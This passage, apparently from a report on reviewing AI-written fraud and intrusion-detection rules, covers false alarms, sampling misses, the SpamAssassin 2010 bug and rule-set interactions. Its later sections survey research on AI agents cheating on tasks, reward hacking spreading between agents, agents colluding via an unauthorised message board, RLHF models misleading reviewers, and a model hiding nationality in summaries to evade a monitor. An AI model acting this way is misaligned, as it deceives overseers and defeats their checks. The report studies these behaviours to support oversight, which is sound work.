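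Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful intrusion detection can be, and that the limit depends partly on how people respond to alarms. By the break-even calculation, 100 false alarms for every two real ones would be acceptable if a missed intrusion cost at least 50 times as much as investigating a false alarm, which is often true. But the calculation assumes that someone investigates every alarm. Axelsson expected people to start ignoring a detector well before false alarms reached that ratio. This expectation came from research in power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

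Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, found an even lower proportion of real attacks in practice. They studied the security operations centre of a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. Of 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, only 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from attacks that succeeded. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were what they call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched something with an acceptable explanation. They couldn't determine the cause of the remaining 24%.

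These categories also affect the precision measured in a replay. The precision of those alerts was at least 27% if the stated objective is to detect every attempted attack, but 0.01% if it is to detect successful attacks. The reviewer therefore has to decide what counts as harmful before anyone labels the data.

### Estimating what the rule misses

False positives are relatively easy to count because they are all among the events the rule flags, while misses are scattered among the events it doesn't flag. The payment rule declines 300 payments and accepts 999,700, of which 760 are fraudulent. If analysts checked a random 10,000 of the accepted payments, they would expect to find about eight frauds, but by chance they could easily find as few as three or as many as 13. Since each fraud in the sample represents about 100 among the accepted payments, their estimate could be anywhere from 300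 to 1,300 misses. At two minutes per payment, checking the sample would take more than 330 hours.

Sampling suspicious payments more heavily gives a better estimate for the same effort. Suppose the firm's statistical model flags 20,000 of the accepted payments as somewhat suspicious, and these include 600 of the 760 frauds. Analysts check 2,000 payments from this group and 8,000 from the rest.

| Group | Payments | Frauds | Payments checked | Frauds found, on average | Each fraud found represents |
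|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 60 | 10 |
| Everything else | 979,700 | 160 | 8,000 | 1.3 | about 122 |

The analysts now find about 61 frauds. To estimate the total, they multiply the frauds found in each group by the number that each one represents and add the results, which gives 60 × 10 + 1.3 × 122, or about 760. The estimate's typical error (its standard deviation) falls from about 275 frauds to about 160. A simple random sample would need about 30,000 payments to be as precise.

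Without the multiplication, 61 frauds among 10,000 payments would give a fraud rate of 0.6%, eight times the true rate. Deng makes the same point about audits that select some payments more often than others. The analysts must therefore record how likely each payment was to be selected.

Nearly all the discoveries are in the suspicious group, but an estimate based on that group alone would leave out the 160 frauds that the statistical model misses, which are the ones the firm is least likely to find in any other way. The sample from the ordinary group still gives only a rough idea of their number, and there is about a one in four chance that it contains no fraud at all.

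A reviewer who only has to choose between two versions of a rule doesn't need to estimate all the misses. Both versions treat most payments alike, so analysts can check a sample of the payments that one version flags and the other doesn't.

Random sampling is less practical in network security because successful attacks are so rare. The alternative is to start with attacks discovered some other way and check which ones the rules caught. Yang and colleagues did this with forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the period their alert data covered. Four of those attacks were undetectable from the network alerts.

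In another case, in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password and downloaded malicious files. The break-in set off no alert. The first alert came when the attacker used the server to scan 250 other computers, and about 1,100 more alerts followed over the next three and a half hours. An attacker who had been less conspicuous after the break-in might have gone unnoticed.

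Eleven attacks are too few to give a reliable rate. At 95% confidence, the true share of attacks like these four could be from about 11% to 69%. Other tools at the centre, such as those that monitor individual computers, may also catch attacks that network alerts miss. However, the 11 include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. A replay that relied on past network alerts for its labels would have counted at least four successful attacks as harmless traffic, and any new rule that caught them would have seemed to produce false positives.

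### SpamAssassin on 1 January 2010

Some faults don't show up in a replay, however carefully the reviewer designs it. Versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 of SpamAssassin, a widely used free spam filter, had such a fault in a rule described as "The date is grossly in the future." Each rule adds points to the score of any email it matches, and by default the filter treats an email as spam at 5.0 points. The idea behind the rule was reasonable, because some spammers put future dates on their emails to keep them at the top of the inbox, as a reader pointed out under LWN's *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010).

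But the blog post *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) shows that the rule looked for "20" followed by a digit from 1 to 9 and then any digit. It therefore matched every year from 2010 to 2099, without comparing the email's date with the current date.

SpamAssassin's developers set the points for each rule with a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many sets of scores, keeps the best and varies them. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes the data as about a million real emails that some 15 volunteers had sorted by hand into spam and legitimate mail. The algorithm searched for the scores that would classify the most of these emails correctly. Romero's *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam* (2010) reports that it gave the date rule between 2.075 and 3.554 points in the four standard configurations.

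When 2010 began, the rule started to match almost every new email. In configurations where it added about 3.5 points, an email needed only 1.5 more to reach the spam threshold of 5.0. Over the first 13 hours of the year, the filter wrongly classified 2% of legitimate email as spam, according to *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), a blog post by the developer who had handled the original fix. That rate was about 50 times Apache SpamAssassin's target of roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate emails (0.04%), which the project gives in a later file of default scores.

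The developers had known about the fault for more than a year. Lee Maguire noticed it in late 2008, and a corrected rule went into the development version on 30 June 2009, but the developer forgot to copy it into the stable version that most people used. In the Slashdot discussion *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (SEWilco, 2010), Daryl O'Shea, the project's vice president, added that nobody had put the correction into the channel for rule updates either. The project released it there on 1 January 2010 and apologised in O'Shea's *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (2010). But the correction only changed the first year that the rule matched from 2010 to 2020.

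Past mail could not expose the fault because all of it was sent before 2010. Any email in the collection dated 2010 or later was probably spam, apart from a few messages from computers with wrong clocks, so the algorithm was right on that evidence to give the rule a high score. Apache SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* tells developers to check the results on a separate subset of the emails, but that subset had the same gap. Replaying the rule on a later period would not have helped either, since even the emails from December 2009 predated the change. If the rule had flagged none of a million legitimate emails, the 3/n formula would have put its false positive rate below three in a million, even though the rule was about to start matching nearly everything.

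Maguire found the fault without any test data, apparently by reading the rule. The developer suggested that the genetic algorithm shouldn't give such a simple rule a high score unless a person had vetted it.

### Synthetic test events

A tester could also have found the problem by taking an ordinary legitimate email, setting both its date and the mail server's clock to 1 January 2010, and running the rule. The rule would have matched even though the email was not from the future. The same test with a date in 2020 would have shown that the emergency correction only postponed the fault.

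Some changes to an event should not change a rule's result. For example, if every date in an event and the computer's clock move forward by the same amount, a rule about future dates should give the same answer. The tester can check this without knowing what email will look like in ten years.

For the payment firm, the reviewer can invent similar events from the acceptance statement:

| Invented payment | Correct result | Fault it could reveal |
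|---|---|---|
| A payment that the rule accepts today, with all dates and the clock moved forward two years | Still accepted | A fixed date in the rule |
| A large purchase by a new customer who has just emigrated | Identity check | No way for an honest customer to complete the purchase |
| A stolen card used for a large cross-border purchase at a trusted merchant | Declined or checked | An exclusion that is too broad |
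| A large purchase from a new account with no country recorded for the card | Whatever the firm has decided for missing data | A condition that an empty field can never meet |

The draft rule fails on the emigrant and the stolen card.

Ideally, the reviewer writes these events before reading the rule and does not show them to the AI author. A rule will match test events built from its own keywords, and *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) shows how little such a match would prove. The paper's rules come from fixed templates and look for phrases that people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions, such as "developer mode". When tested on 50 harmful requests from a public collection that the templates' author had never seen, the rules caught none. The requests were in plain language, without any of the expected phrases. This was a severe test for rules written to detect such phrases,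 but an organisation that expected them to catch harmful requests in general would need to know the result.

A similar problem arises when the AI author builds its own test environment. In Yamamoto and Katsurai's system, the same language model describes an attack and writes the imitation server used to test that description. If the model misunderstands how the device works, the server may contain the same misunderstanding, and the description will pass. Running a real attack on an isolated machine is a more convincing test, and it can be cheap. Botelho spent about $0.36 on cloud computing to run live malware against the eight rules Claude had written.

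Invented events can show that a rule makes a particular mistake, but not how often it will. One emigrant in a test could represent two customers a day or 2,000. If the stored data includes such customers, the reviewer can estimate the number from the replay. If the data has no examples of an event, as with email from 2010, the reviewer has to judge how common the event will become. That would have been easy for the date rule.

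## Judging the rule as part of the whole rule set

So far, the payment firm's figures were calculated as if the draft were its only rule. A real firm runs dozens or hundreds of rules, and a new one matters only where it changes a decision the others would have made. The reviewer therefore needs to replay the whole rule set with and without the draft and compare the decisions.

### Overlap, priorities and shared lists

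Suppose the firm's existing rules already stop 235 of the 240 frauds that the draft matches, but only 5 of the 60 legitimate payments.

| Per day | The draft on its own | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 300 | 60 |
| Fraudulent | 240 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 60 | 55 |
| Precision | 80% | 8% |
| Net gain | $34,800 | −$350 |

The precision of the added declines is below the break-even point of 12%, so the firm would lose $350 a day by approving the rule, even though the rule is 80% precise. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because an obvious fraud may set off several rules, while each rule also makes some mistakes that the others don't.

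Priorities can make a rule's own score even more misleading. Many payment systems have rules that accept a payment and override any rule that would decline it. Suppose the AI author proposes accepting every payment from a device that the customer has used for a year. The rule matches 10,000 payments a day, of which 9,900 are legitimate, so it is right 99% of the time. But 99.9% of all the firm's payments are legitimate, so a rule that accepted payments at random would be right more often. The proposed rule only changes the outcome for payments that other rules would have declined. If there are 120 of those and 100 are fraudulent, the rule saves $400 by sparing 20 honest customers and loses $15,000 to fraud.

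*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes similar effects in the systems of Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. A low-priority rule can perform very well on the few payments that reach it but badly if applied to all of them. Turning off a high-priority rule also lets lower-priority rules take effect, which can change decisions in ways that the rules' individual scores would not predict.

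The team demonstrated this on artificial data with 98 rules. The full set had a recall of 13%. After a search program turned off 45 rules, recall rose to 53%, while the share of transactions flagged rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. Turning off a rule that declines payments or alerts an analyst can't raise recall, so the gain must have come from turning off rules that accepted payments and outranked the others.

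Rules also affect each other through shared lists. One rule may add a card or an email address to a blocklist when it matches, and another may decline every later payment that uses anything on the list. If someone turns off the rule that adds entries, the rule that checks the list will match less often, even though nobody has changed it.

A blocklist can also multiply a rule's mistakes. The draft rule wrongly declines 60 payments a day. If it also put those customers' cards on a blocklist, and each customer tried to pay three more times over the following weeks, the firm would eventually decline 240 legitimate payments a day because of this rule. That exceeds the limit of 200 in the acceptance statement, but an ordinary report would attribute 180 of them to the rule that checks the list.

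### How ARMS evaluates a rule set

ARMS is a program that evaluates a set of existing rules and looks for a smaller or better one. It starts from a table showing which rules matched each past transaction, so it can test a new combination without running the rules again. For each transaction, it does the following:

1. It removes the matches of any rules that are off in the combination it is testing.
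2. It removes blocklist matches that would not have happened, because the rule that created the entry is off.
3. It takes the action of the highest-priority rule that remains.
4. It compares that action with the transaction's label and counts a correct decision, a false positive or a miss.

The totals give the precision and recall of the whole set. The user also writes a formula for what makes one set better than another, such as having fewer rules and alerts while keeping recall above a limit.

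With 193 rules there are about 10⁵⁸ possible combinations, far too many to test. ARMS can instead try random combinations, add rules one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, or use a genetic algorithm like the one that set SpamAssassin's scores. Adding rules one at a time can go wrong when rules overlap, because the best single rule may combine badly with all the others, while two weaker rules would have done better together.

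Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS on six months of data from two online merchants. They used one month to search for combinations, the next to choose among them, and a third to measure the result.

| | First merchant | Second merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | nearly 200 | 77, rising to 90 |
| Limit on the search | keep at least 95% of the original recall | no rise in the false positive rate |
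| Share of rules still needed | about 50% | about 20% |

These are large reductions, especially as data scientists had tuned both systems by hand for years. But the first merchant's limit for "keeping performance" allowed the loss of up to one in twenty frauds that the old rules caught. That merchant's system had declined about 14 times as many transactions as there were confirmed frauds. Nobody knew how many of those declines were correct, so the team left the decline rules out of the search. The team tested the smaller rule sets only on past data, not in production.

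A smaller set can also fail soon after it is chosen. At the second merchant, the sets built by adding one rule at a time broke their limit in two of the four test periods.

Another way to find out which rules matter is to divide the credit for the set's results among them. A rule's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the improvement the rule brings when the rules are switched on one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose rule A stops 200 frauds on its own, rule B stops 180, and together they stop 210. If A comes first, it gets credit for 200 and B for 10. If B comes first, it gets credit for 180 and A for 30. A's Shapley value is therefore (200 + 30)/2 = 115 and B's is (10 + 180)/2 = 95, which add up to the 210 frauds they stop together.

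Gianini and others used these values to cut a set of 51 card-fraud rules to 30 with the same F-score, according to Aparício and colleagues. The method did not account for priorities, different actions or blocklists.

Shapley values divide credit fairly among rules, but a reviewer needs to know how many more frauds a draft would stop if added to the existing rules. If A is already running and B is the draft, approving B will stop 10 more frauds, not 95. Ranking rules by Shapley value can also lead a reviewer to keep duplicates. Two identical rules that stop the same 200 frauds would get 100 each and rank above a rule that stops 60 frauds no other rule catches. Keeping the top two would stop 200 frauds, while keeping one duplicate and the third rule would stop 260.

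The idea of selecting rules as a group is older than either method. In 1999, Rosset and others described a program for detecting telephone fraud that learned rules and then selected among them. Aparício and colleagues share that work's aim, which they describe as finding a set of rules that is good as a whole, rather than rules that are each good individually.

### Why rule sets keep growing

Few organisations select rules this way. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks. The company used three commercial collections of rules and one of its own, totalling about 130,000 rules, with records from 2008 to 2021. In nine years of alert data, the rules produced 62 million alerts, and analysts investigated 1.2% of them.

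672 rules, or 0.5%, produced 80% of the alerts. The paper's abstract extends this figure to incidents, the cases that analysts investigated, but its detailed results show that incidents were spread over thousands of rules and that only 89 of those 672 contributed to any. A firm that judged its rules by how often they match would therefore keep many that rarely lead to an investigation.

Most of the rules, about 85%, appear never to have produced an alert. The share is approximate because some of the rules are newer than the alert data, which ends in 2018, and because the records leave out commercial rules that their publishers deleted before then.

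People rarely changed these rules either. Depending on the collection, 65% to 97% had never had a meaningful update, and deletions were rare apart from occasional purges. One analyst said, "we tend to only delete rules if they're actually, like, flooding." Among the company's own rules, those that had caused a false positive incident got about twice as many updates as those whose incidents were all real.

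Later interviews help explain this. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 people at nine organisations who write or manage intrusion rules. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it produced, and 16 mentioned false positives, but only three named misses as a main concern. One of the three worked in incident response, where people deal with the consequences of a miss.

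This isn't necessarily carelessness, because analysts see false positives but may never learn of a miss, and the organisations had almost no way to feed misses back into their rules. One analyst's team tested new rules on its biggest customers' traffic and took the absence of alerts as a sign that a rule was well written. That is a reasonable way to catch rules that produce too many alerts, but a rule that can never match anything would also pass.

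Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, found a more complicated pattern than the steady narrowing that would result if complaints about false positives were the only pressure on rules. They traced 6,859 rules through up to nine years of changes in two public collections, Sigma and one from the software company Splunk. They reduced each version to its logical conditions so that changes in layout or wording would not count. About 56% of the rules had their logic changed at least once, which suggests that people maintain these collections more actively than the network rules in the earlier study.

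Long and Evans then had GPT-5 infer the purpose of each change from the text. In Sigma, 41% of changes widened what a rule covered and 30% reduced false positives. In Splunk's collection the shares were 36% and 18%, although the second is probably too low because the model could not classify a third of the changes. More than a quarter of all the rules had undergone both kinds of change at some point. These labels describe what each change seems meant to do, and nobody measured its effect on real events.

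One Splunk rule looks for the creation of an account and its promotion to administrator. A broad version groups the two events by time and can match even if only one occurred, while a strict version requires both. The maintainers switched from the broad version to the strict one and straight back, then tried a combination about 13 months later. Each change may have looked sensible compared with the previous version. A reviewer who could see the rule's history would know that others had already tried and abandoned the proposed version, and could ask what had changed since.

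The history can also show that a growing list of exclusions is harmless. One Sigma rule, for example, detects attackers who rename well-known system tools to disguise them. Whenever its maintainers add a tool to the list of targets, they also have to exclude copies that still have their normal names. An exclusion added without a matching new target would deserve more suspicion.

### When an AI author writes hundreds of rules

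AI can add rules to a set much faster than people can. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes RuleLLM, a system that uses GPT-4o to write rules from malicious Python packages, which attackers publish hoping programmers will install them. Newer models would probably write better rules, but the experiment shows how a large rule set can differ from the individual rules in it.

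RuleLLM generated 452 YARA rules, which find patterns in files, and 311 Semgrep rules, which search program code. The team ran them on 1,633 malicious packages and 500 popular legitimate ones. The set as a whole had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8%, far better than two existing collections of rules written by people.

But 65 of the YARA rules and 62 of the Semgrep rules, together 17% of the set, matched no malicious packages. Ten YARA rules each matched more than 100, and one that looks for fake version numbers matched 568. The set's high recall is therefore weak evidence that any particular rule is useful.

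The set's precision is misleading too. With 91.8% recall, the rules found about 1,499 of the malicious packages. With 85.2% precision, they must also have flagged about 260 of the 500 legitimate ones, or roughly half. Precision was still high because the test contained three times as many malicious packages as legitimate ones.

Many of the individual rules were much better than that. For example, 278 of the YARA rules had a precision of about 98%. False positives add up across a set, because one mistaken rule is enough to flag a harmless package. If each of m rules wrongly flags a share f of harmless events, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one rule flags is

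1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With 763 rules that each flag one harmless package in 1,000, this comes to 53%. A few broad rules probably caused many of RuleLLM's mistakes, but the calculation shows that a set can be unusable even if a reviewer would approve every rule in it. Likewise, fifty rules could each stay within the payment firm's limit of 200 wrong declines a day and together decline 10,000 legitimate payments a day, so the firm also needs a limit for the whole set.

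AI can also help prune a rule set. *RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for redundant rules and leaves people to decide what to do with them. It converts each rule's text into a list of numbers and uses these lists to find the five most similar rules. A language model then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 100. If the score is at least 75, the model compares the two rules' coverage, speed and likely false positives, then recommends keeping the better rule, merging the two or keeping both.

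The team tested RuleGenie on 2,347 Sigma rules and 1,640 Splunk rules, including 139 and 58 known redundant rules, respectively. With its two main models, the system found 80% to 100% of the redundant rules, depending on the task. Analysts judged 67% to 95% of its recommendations correct. Even at 95%, about one recommendation in twenty would be wrong, and accepting a wrong one could remove the only rule that detects a particular attack.

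RuleGenie bases its recommendations on the rules' text, and Shukla and colleagues do not describe replaying the rules on events first. Rules with similar text can behave very differently, so before deleting a rule, the reviewer should replay events through the whole set without it. A logic solver can sometimes prove that another rule matches every event the deleted one could. Even then, the reviewer needs to check that the remaining rule has the same action, a high enough priority and the same effect on shared lists.

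### The case for rules that never match

A rule that never matches can still be useful. Several organisations in Vermeer and colleagues' interviews kept such rules to protect against rare but very damaging attacks. Analysts in the earlier study added that an attacker might still use an old version of a tool, so a rule that once worked was worth leaving on. In that study, though, the company's own rules led to the most incidents per week when they were new, and the number dropped within several weeks and then levelled off.

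A lack of matches is weak evidence that a rule is useless. If an attack reaches a firm once every ten years on average, a year of stored events has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A rule that prevented $1 million in damage by stopping that attack would be worth $100,000 a year on average, even though it would match nothing in most years. It would also cost very little, because a rule that never matches causes no false positives.

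This is a problem for programs like ARMS. At both merchants, the formula used to score rule sets rewarded having fewer rules. A rule with no matches in the data adds nothing to recall, so turning it off always improves the score. Some of the rules that ARMS classed as unnecessary may have protected against frauds that did not occur in those months. ARMS lets a firm mark rules as mandatory, which the firm could use to keep rules that target rare attacks.

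However, the defence applies only to rules that would work if the attack came. RuleLLM's 127 unmatched rules are hard to defend this way. The system wrote its rules from the same collection of malicious packages that the team tested them on, and a rule that fails to match the examples it was written from is probably broken.

The reviewer can tell the two kinds of silent rule apart by creating the event the rule is meant to detect, either by staging the attack on an isolated machine or by inventing a payment the rule should catch. If the rule matches and takes effect with the rest of the set running, it provides cover and should stay. If it doesn't, someone should repair or delete it. The reviewer should also check whether the rule's target still exists. Five of the seven organisations that tailored their rules to a particular network removed old rules once the network no longer needed them,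 for instance after a software update.

### Small losses that add up

Most changes to a mature rule set are small, and a firm may approve any change that loses less than 1% of recall. Suppose the payment firm's rules together stop 800 of the 1,000 frauds a day, and the AI author proposes a series of changes to reduce false positives. Each change loses 0.5% of the frauds the rules still stop, so after n changes they stop 800 × 0.995ⁿ frauds a day.

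| Changes approved | Share of the original recall left | Frauds stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 800 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 796 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 761 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 623 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 485 |

After a hundred changes that each passed the test, the firm has only 61% of its original recall and loses $47,250 more a day to fraud. An AI author that proposed two changes each working day would reach this point in ten weeks. The limit in the ARMS experiment could have the same effect. A firm that repeated the search ten times, keeping 95% of its current recall each time, could end up with 60% of its original recall.

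The fault is that the firm compares each change with the current rules, which already include all the earlier losses. It can instead save a copy of the rule set at a particular date as a fixed baseline and decide how much recall it is willing to lose in total. For each proposed change, the reviewer then replays the complete rule set that would result and compares it with the saved copy. With a total allowance of 2%, the firm could approve four of these changes, but the fifth would bring the loss to 2.5%.

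A change that exceeds the allowance may still be worthwhile. Missing four frauds a day costs $600, so the change pays for itself if it prevents more than 30 wrong declines. But the people who wrote the acceptance statement should decide whether to accept it after seeing the total loss, and should record why. Only they should be able to replace the baseline. If the AI author or a hurried reviewer could reset it after each change, the firm would again be comparing every proposal with the day before.

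The total can hide losses that matter. If a series of changes stops 50 more stolen-card frauds but 50 fewer account takeovers, overall recall stays the same. The firm should therefore set separate allowances for the main kinds of fraud. It should do the same for wrong declines among the customers whom the acceptance statement protects, because small increases in false positives also add up.

Testing a change on recorded attacks can also fail to reveal a small loss. If a change loses 0.5% of attacks, a security team with 200 recorded attacks has about a 37% chance of seeing no loss at all. Comparing the result with a fixed baseline helps, because the combined loss from several such changes is more likely to show up than the loss from any one of them. Rules can overlap, just as exclusions can, so sometimes the loss stays at zero until the last change. If two rules stop the same 50 frauds and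 the AI author proposes deleting each one as redundant, either deletion alone loses nothing, but approving both loses all 50. The reviewer should therefore replay all pending changes together before any of them takes effect.

The baseline has to stay fixed, but the firm needs to add recent events to the test because fraudsters adapt. It should run the saved rules and the proposed set on both the recent and the older events. On recent fraud alone, the saved rules may do so badly that almost any new set looks like an improvement, even one that no longer stops older kinds of fraud.

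## Looking for a pattern across an AI author's proposals

When a hundred small changes each weaken a rule set slightly, the reviewer needs to know whether they share a cause. The AI author may be optimising something other than the stated objective, but a single rule rarely shows this because many objectives can produce the same rule. For example, the payment firm's trusted-merchant exclusion would read the same whether the AI author was minimising complaints, maximising precision or repeating what reviewers had approved before.

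Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a famous example of this problem. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. Until someone moved the coin, nobody could tell whether the AI was looking for the coin or just running right.

A long series of proposals reveals more because small differences in frequency add up. Suppose that 10% of the exclusions from an AI author serving the stated objective would benefit large merchants, compared with 30% from one minimising complaints. The reviewer starts with a 1% suspicion that the firm has the second kind. One exclusion that benefits large merchants triples the odds, which raises the suspicion to only 3%. But if 12 of the AI author's 40 exclusions benefit them, the odds rise by a factor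 of

3¹² × (0.7/0.9)²⁸ ≈ 467

and the suspicion becomes about 83%. The second term accounts for the 28 exclusions that benefit someone else. These percentages are guesses, and there are usually more than two explanations, so a real reviewer would treat such a result as a reason to investigate.

### Gaming the test

Most evidence that AI systems satisfy a test instead of its purpose comes from work other than writing detection rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an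 agent freeing up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. An AI author told to reduce alerts could do much the same by excluding whatever causes most of them.

Cheating can greatly inflate a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Their methods included searching the internet for published solutions and reading the answer from the test system's own files. Strict instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they made four models cheat more. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A firm should still tell its AI author not to game the checks, but a check designed to catch one shortcut may miss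 another.

Asking the AI author whether it gamed a check isn't enough. All five models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI looked for cheating by having a language model review what each AI had done, and it warns that this method may miss some cases.

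AI authors can also learn shortcuts from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 33% cheated. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat persisted when agents moved on to a different problem with nothing in the record. The cheating rate there was 70% for agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose earlier record had been empty.

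Many AI authors draft from an archive of earlier rules and reviewers' comments. Vaid's results suggest that the firm should remove from this archive any drafts that gamed a check, because labelling them "rejected" gives little protection. The firm should also keep AI authors from exchanging messages that nobody monitors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to work together on fooling a benchmark's automated scorer.

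### Winning the reviewer's approval

A person's approval is also a kind of test, and a model can learn to pass it through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, and programmers had ten minutes to check a program.

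| Task | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings from this kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with ratings from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which is roughly how their programmers checked code. After this training, some of the model's incorrect programs passed every test the programmers wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on those tests.

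The study was influential, but its evidence has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The code cut the texts so short during training that the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. After correcting this in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, because the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They did not repeat the tests with people. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They may be more informative about cases where neither the author nor the judge has the facts, because then only a convincing answer can earn a reward. A reviewer who approves rules based on their titles and precision figures puts an AI author in a similar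 position.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, provide better evidence about how training affects a model's response to its graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded one way of writing loops while OpenAI's leaders preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. They measured how often each copy used the first style and subtracted one rate from the other. A large difference in the grader's favour means the model follows what it was taught the grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes.

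This difference tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, while the differences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed near zero. Late in the run, even the model's decision whether to keep a promise to a supervisor depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The tested versions had no safety training, so released models may behave better. But the results show that a model can learn to follow its grader without anyone intending it. If a firm trains an AI author on its reviewers' approvals, those reviewers are the grader.

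### Training on approval one step at a time

One training method uses approval to prevent a different problem, in which a model carries out a harmful plan over several steps that each look acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow it, so at step t the model learns to maximise

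r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

where T is the last step. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, a(t), so that the model maximises

r(t) + a(t)

To give approval, the overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what actually happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which the researchers scored on those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs scored high on them but did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but were better.

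In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as sound, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it called the same finances a matter for "careful consideration". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The researchers exposed the problem by swapping nationalities and seeing the decisions change. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

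An AI author could spread a similar plan over several proposals. It might propose a list of "low-risk merchants" one week and a rule that exempts everyone on the list a month later. If the firm trained it on the following quarter's alert volume, ordinary reinforcement learning could reward the AI for proposing the list because the later rule used it to remove alerts. MONA would remove that incentive, because the first proposal would be rewarded only for what the overseer thought of it at the time.

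With MONA, however, the AI still has an incentive to win approval for a single bad rule. If the reviewer likes high precision, an exclusion that raises precision will earn a reward even if it lets through a great deal of fraud. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a MONA model still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its work. The model may also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

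The method also fails if approval depends too much on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden nationality came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from this problem and warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. This complicates rule review because the reviewer needs a replay, which is a simulated outcome, to decide whether a rule should run. One solution might be for the reviewer to record one judgement after reading the rule but before seeing the replay, and another afterwards. The firm would use only the first for training.

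### Audits of models with hidden objectives

To test whether auditors can discover what a model is optimising, researchers have trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged others to find it. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of them, such as that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

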